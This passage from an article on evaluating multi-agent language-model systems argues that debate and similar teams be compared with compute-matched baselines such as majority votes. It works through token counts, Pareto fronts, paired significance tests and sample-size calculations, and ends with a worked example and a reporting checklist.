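| One response, with a prompt for extended reasoning | 46.4 | 1,120 |
| Vote over 16 responses | 58.1 | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7 | 19,571 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0 | 19,144 |

Debate scored 15.9 percentage points higher than a single response. But changing the prompt alone added 5.6 points without using more tokens, and the vote scored 1.4 points higher than debate with 29 per cent fewer tokens. Using real messages instead of irrelevant ones added only 1.7 points. The sample of 250 questions is too small to distinguish the 1.4-point and 1.7-point differences from zero, but it is large enough to show that debate is unlikely to lead the vote by more than 3.5 points.

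The prompt for extended reasoning failed to test longer thinking, because this model has no thinking mode and wrote slightly less when told to reason at length. A paper that uses a long-thinking control should therefore report how many tokens the agent was allowed and how many it used.

Irrelevant messages made a bigger difference in a second experiment, where no agent had all the evidence. Each of 200 questions had four candidates and ten criteria for choosing among them. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that together favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time. A vote over 30 responses from agents with the same partial views, using nearly the same number of tokens, found it 1.0 per cent of the time.

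A paper that compared debate only with the vote could have reported a 17-point gain from pooling evidence. But the team that received irrelevant messages scored 24.8 per cent, and guessing would score 25. Only 6 per cent of the questions had every agent mention both of its extra criteria. Debate probably beat the vote because it sometimes moved agents off the wrong candidate, and irrelevant text did that more often. One agent with all ten criteria scored 92.5 per cent and used 777 tokens, so a paper that splits information among agents should also report the score of a single agent that has all of it.

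The choice of baseline also often changes whether published systems come out ahead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, including 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy response and was also tested against a vote or another method that uses several samples. In 53 of these, the system did not beat the multi-sample method. Most of those 53 leads over the greedy response were small enough to be noise. For 109 of the 516 system configurations in the collection, the published figures don't show whether the system would win at equal compute, because it beat a baseline that had less compute or an unknown amount. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions don't describe the whole literature.

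Good methods can beat baselines that are given many attempts. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) describes an agent that builds a library of subroutines from earlier tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 75.0 per cent on murder mysteries and 68.9 per cent on puzzles about where objects are, while a vote over 20 responses scored 66.0 and 45.3. Extra attempts probably don't explain leads of 9.0 and 23.6 points. A complete comparison would also count tokens, including those used to build the library.

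### When answers can't be counted

For essays, plans and programs, four of the seven controls need little or no change. The other three, the two majority votes and the roster vote, need a substitute for counting votes, and there are three main candidates.

If a program can check the output, researchers can generate several independent drafts and keep one that passes. The tests used to choose the draft must be different from the ones used to score it, or the baseline's score will be inflated. Alternatively, a language model can read all the drafts and choose one. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one such method, Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model picks the draft most consistent with the rest. The tokens used for this selection count towards the budget. Reading nine 1,000-token drafts uses 9,000 tokens, so the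 baseline can include fewer drafts.

The third option is the *medoid*, the draft most similar to all the others by a fixed measure such as the share of words in common. Suppose drafts A and B have a similarity of 0.7, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4. The totals are 1.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.9 for C, so the program picks A. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi provides software for this. Choosing the medoid keeps the baseline free of exchange, because no model reads another's draft. However, two drafts can share most of their words and still disagree on the point that matters.

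Any checker available to the multi-agent system should also be available to the baseline. In one of the nine studies, a hand-built team of expert agents scored 96.5 per cent on the SMFR benchmark, while a vote over five responses scored 57.0. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the difference to specialised tools and checkers that the vote didn't have. The team may well be the better product, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using several agents and how much came from the tools.

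### Cost and accuracy on one chart

A comparison at a single budget can miss a method that does better at a slightly higher or lower one. A paper can instead plot accuracy against cost for every setting and look for the *Pareto front*, the settings that no other setting beats on both. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for this kind of evaluation in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) and applied it to agents that solve the 164 HumanEval problems. They ran each agent five times and plotted the spread in both cost and accuracy.

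They also drew straight lines between points on the front, because a developer can mix methods. Suppose one response costs 1 cent and scores 70 per cent, a vote costs 9 cents and scores 78, and a debate costs 5 cents and scores 73. Neither simpler method beats the debate on both cost and accuracy, so the debate is on the front. But a developer who tossed a coin to choose between the simpler methods for each question would pay 5 cents on average and score 74 per cent, so a new method should beat that mixture too.

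*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a later project by some of the same researchers, extended the approach to nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the front in only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on the front. The project mostly compared models and the software around them, so it provides little evidence about teams. It does show that such charts are feasible on a large scale.

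A baseline's accuracy curve has to extend to at least the compute used by the system being tested. In the MMLU-Pro experiment above, the debate used 1.4 times as many tokens as the largest vote, so the comparison assumed that the vote's accuracy stayed level beyond 16 responses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later added eight responses per question, and debate's deficit grew from 1.5 points to 2.6. If the vote had stopped at eight responses, debate would have appeared to lead by 1.4 points. All three differences are within the margin of error, but a paper could have presented either a lead or a deficit as its result.

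One objection to compute matching is that no unit is neutral. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto front for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the front for accuracy and price in only one. The best response is to publish the raw counts, so that anyone can redo the comparison in another unit, and to choose the unit for the main claim before seeing the results. A gain that appears only in some units can still be useful to people whose limits are measured in those units.

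### Tuning on both sides

Researchers usually spend much more time tuning their own method than the baseline. To make this visible, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* (2019) that researchers plot the best score they would expect from one tuning trial, from two, and so on, instead of reporting only the best score they obtained. They found published comparisons whose results would have changed with more or less tuning.

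Large gains have also shrunk under fair baselines in metric learning, a part of machine learning that trains models to place similar items, such as photographs of the same bird species, close together. Over four years, papers had often reported more than double the accuracy of much older methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions and found that the real improvement was marginal at best.

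Trying many designs also produces false wins. Suppose a researcher tests 20 designs with no real advantage, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of a statistically significant lead by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such lead is about 40 per cent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs with no true gain. A naive test gave a false positive 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for a nested procedure, which keeps the search separate from the final test.

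A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for multiple comparisons, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It works only if the paper discloses all of them. Testing the chosen design and baseline on fresh questions avoids the need for a correction.

### How large a gap has to be

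If a method has accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two methods tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Huang and colleagues reported scores of 83.0 per cent for debate and 88.2 per cent for the vote. On 100 questions, the standard error of that 5.2-point gap would be about 5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. On the 1,319 questions they used, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the gap is nearly four times as large.

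The standard error is smaller when both methods answer the same questions, because only the questions that exactly one method gets right affect the difference between their scores. If the methods disagreed in this way on 12 per cent of the questions here, the standard error would fall to 3.4 points with 100 questions and 0.9 with 1,319. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons like this and a standard error for every score.

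Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, give an example that also shows the limits of a paired test. On 100 shopping tasks from τ²-bench, they compared two ways of telling an agent about earlier failures. "Pull" puts a summary in the prompt, and "intercept" warns the agent when it repeats a failed action. There are no failures to report on the first attempt at a task, so the two should behave identically. The table shows the first-attempt results from two separate runs.

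| Run | Only pull succeeded | Only intercept succeeded | Same outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 9 | 64 | +18 |
| Second | 18 | 21 | 61 | −3 |

In the first run, the two versions disagreed on 36 tasks. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 36 tosses split 27 to 9 or more unevenly only 0.4 per cent of the time. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy made three comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction raises this to 1.2 per cent, still below the usual 5 per cent threshold. But the feature being tested had not yet done anything in that run, and the second run reversed the sign. A paper that stopped after the first run would have reported a significant 18-point gain from the feature.

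Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured noise larger than the gains reported for seven of ten recent multi-agent designs. Those gains may still be real, because the measurement comes from one model and 100 tasks. A larger test would have less noise, and they found that their figure didn't carry over to another model or set of tasks. Their result is still a good reason to repeat a run before publishing, especially when a simulated customer can take each conversation in a different direction.

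Repeated runs of the same question should not be counted as separate questions, because their results may be correlated. Yang and Shi ran each of 50 tasks three times, for 150 conversations per system. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's three conversations together. If results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, treating the 150 conversations as independent would make the estimated standard error about 30 per cent too small.

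Several wins over the same baseline are not independent either. If the baseline has an unlucky run and scores 3 points too low, every system's lead over it is 3 points too high. When ten systems share one baseline and all the scores are equally noisy, a formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper implies that their average lead is only as reliable as the average of about two independent comparisons.

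Researchers can work out the necessary number of questions in advance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent level, they need roughly

n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

questions, where d is the share on which exactly one method is right. If d is 15 per cent, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 470 questions, and 3 points takes about 1,310, almost exactly the size of the GSM8K test set. A single point takes about 11,800. With 100 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points, which is larger than most of the gains in dispute.

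Such calculations can be too optimistic. Before their study, Yang and Shi estimated by simulation that it would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting a moderate link between a single agent's ability and a team's gain. The simulation allowed only for variation between tasks. In the real data, results also varied a great deal between combinations of model and domain, and the estimate of the link was too imprecise to show whether it existed.

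### What conferences ask for

Conference checklists cover some of this. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to say whether they reported error bars and whether they described the compute for their experiments. Its guidance covered the type of hardware, the compute for each run, and whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. The checklist for the main computational linguistics conferences covers model size, the total computing budget, the search for good settings, and whether a score is an average, a maximum or the result of a single run.

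Neither checklist has a question about whether the baseline got as much inference compute as the new method. An author could answer every item truthfully and still compare a method that generates nine responses with a baseline that generates one. The compute items mainly help others reproduce an experiment on their own hardware. They suit multi-agent papers poorly when the models run on a provider's servers, because authors can't know the processor hours, but they can report tokens, calls and price.

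*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) shows that a better report takes little space. Each row of its main table gives a method's accuracy, its generated tokens per question, the accuracy of self-consistency with the same number of tokens, and the paired difference with its interval. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, debate scored 74.0 per cent using 2,539 tokens per question, and self-consistency scored 79.2 per cent, a difference of −5.2 points with an interval from −10.0 to −0.7. The table lacks only a column for input tokens.

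### Small budgets and early ideas

A full set of controls can cost more than the original experiment, which is a serious objection for a small group. But some controls need no extra model calls. When debating agents first answer independently, for example, a program can take a vote over those answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this as the minimum. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, stopping at that vote would have used 78 per cent fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 5.1 to a gain of 3.4. Because the vote uses less compute than the debate, this comparison can rule out a gain but not confirm one.

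A small research group can also concentrate its budget on one large test and run several small ones alongside it, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. The margins of error for a single score were up to 3.0 points in their large test and up to 9.8 in the small ones. This approach is sensible if the paper draws firm conclusions only from the large test and uses the small ones to check for big differences. Publishing every response also helps, because other researchers can then calculate votes and paired tests without paying for new runs.

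Strict requirements could also discourage odd ideas before anyone has had time to improve them. An exploratory paper should be free to compare its method with a single response, provided its abstract names that baseline and doesn't credit the gain to collaboration. Reviewers can also misuse a checklist, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that people could dismiss a system because its resource log is incomplete. A missing measurement leaves a claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

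### A claim of six points

In an invented example, a paper reports that debate adds six points. Three different models debate 500 questions for three passes and answer 380 correctly, or 76.0 per cent. The best of the three models scores 70.0 per cent with one response per question. The debate produces nine responses and uses 12,600 tokens per question, while an independent response uses 500 tokens.

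| Comparison | Accuracy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, one response, original prompt | 70.0 | 6.0 |
| Best model, one response, better prompt | 71.6 | 4.4 |
| Best model, vote over 9 responses | 73.6 | 2.4 |
| Best model, vote over 26 responses | 74.0 | 2.0 |
| Best model, one long chain of thought | 73.0 | 3.0 |
| Roster vote, 9 responses from each model | 75.2 | 0.8 |
| Same team, no exchange | 74.8 | 1.2 |
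| Same team, irrelevant messages | 75.0 | 1.0 |

Of the six points, 1.6 come from the better prompt, 2.4 from voting with at least as many total tokens as the debate, and 1.2 from adding the other two models. The debate beats the roster vote by the remaining 0.8 points, although the roster vote uses slightly more compute, at 13,500 tokens. The next table compares the debate and the roster vote on the same 500 questions.

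| | Vote right | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 358 | 22 |
| Debate wrong | 18 | 102 |

The methods disagree on 40 questions, which split 22 to 18. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 64 per cent of the time. The standard error of the difference is √(22 + 18 − 4²/500) / 500, or 1.3 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.7 to +3.3. The leads over the team without exchange and the team with irrelevant messages are about as small. Detecting a true difference of 0.8 points would take nearly 10,000 questions if the methods disagreed equally often.

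The original comparison can still show that debate beats a single response. If only the debate was right on 60 questions and only the single response was right on 30, the interval for the six-point gain runs from 2.3 to 9.7. The paper could report that result and add that debate's lead over a roster vote with slightly more compute was 0.8 points and could be zero, but it could not attribute the six points to the debate itself.

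A paper that makes a claim of this kind should report:

- the full prompts for both sides, and how many settings the researchers tried for each
- the number of responses, the tokens read and written, the thinking tokens, the price and the time for every method, with unknown values marked as unknown
- the strongest simpler baseline, and the unit in which it had at least as much compute
- the models, tools, tests and information available to each side
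- the number of questions and repeated runs, with a paired difference and its interval
- how many responses were empty, cut off or unreadable, and how the program scored them
- the control without exchange and the one with irrelevant text, if the paper credits the gain to communication
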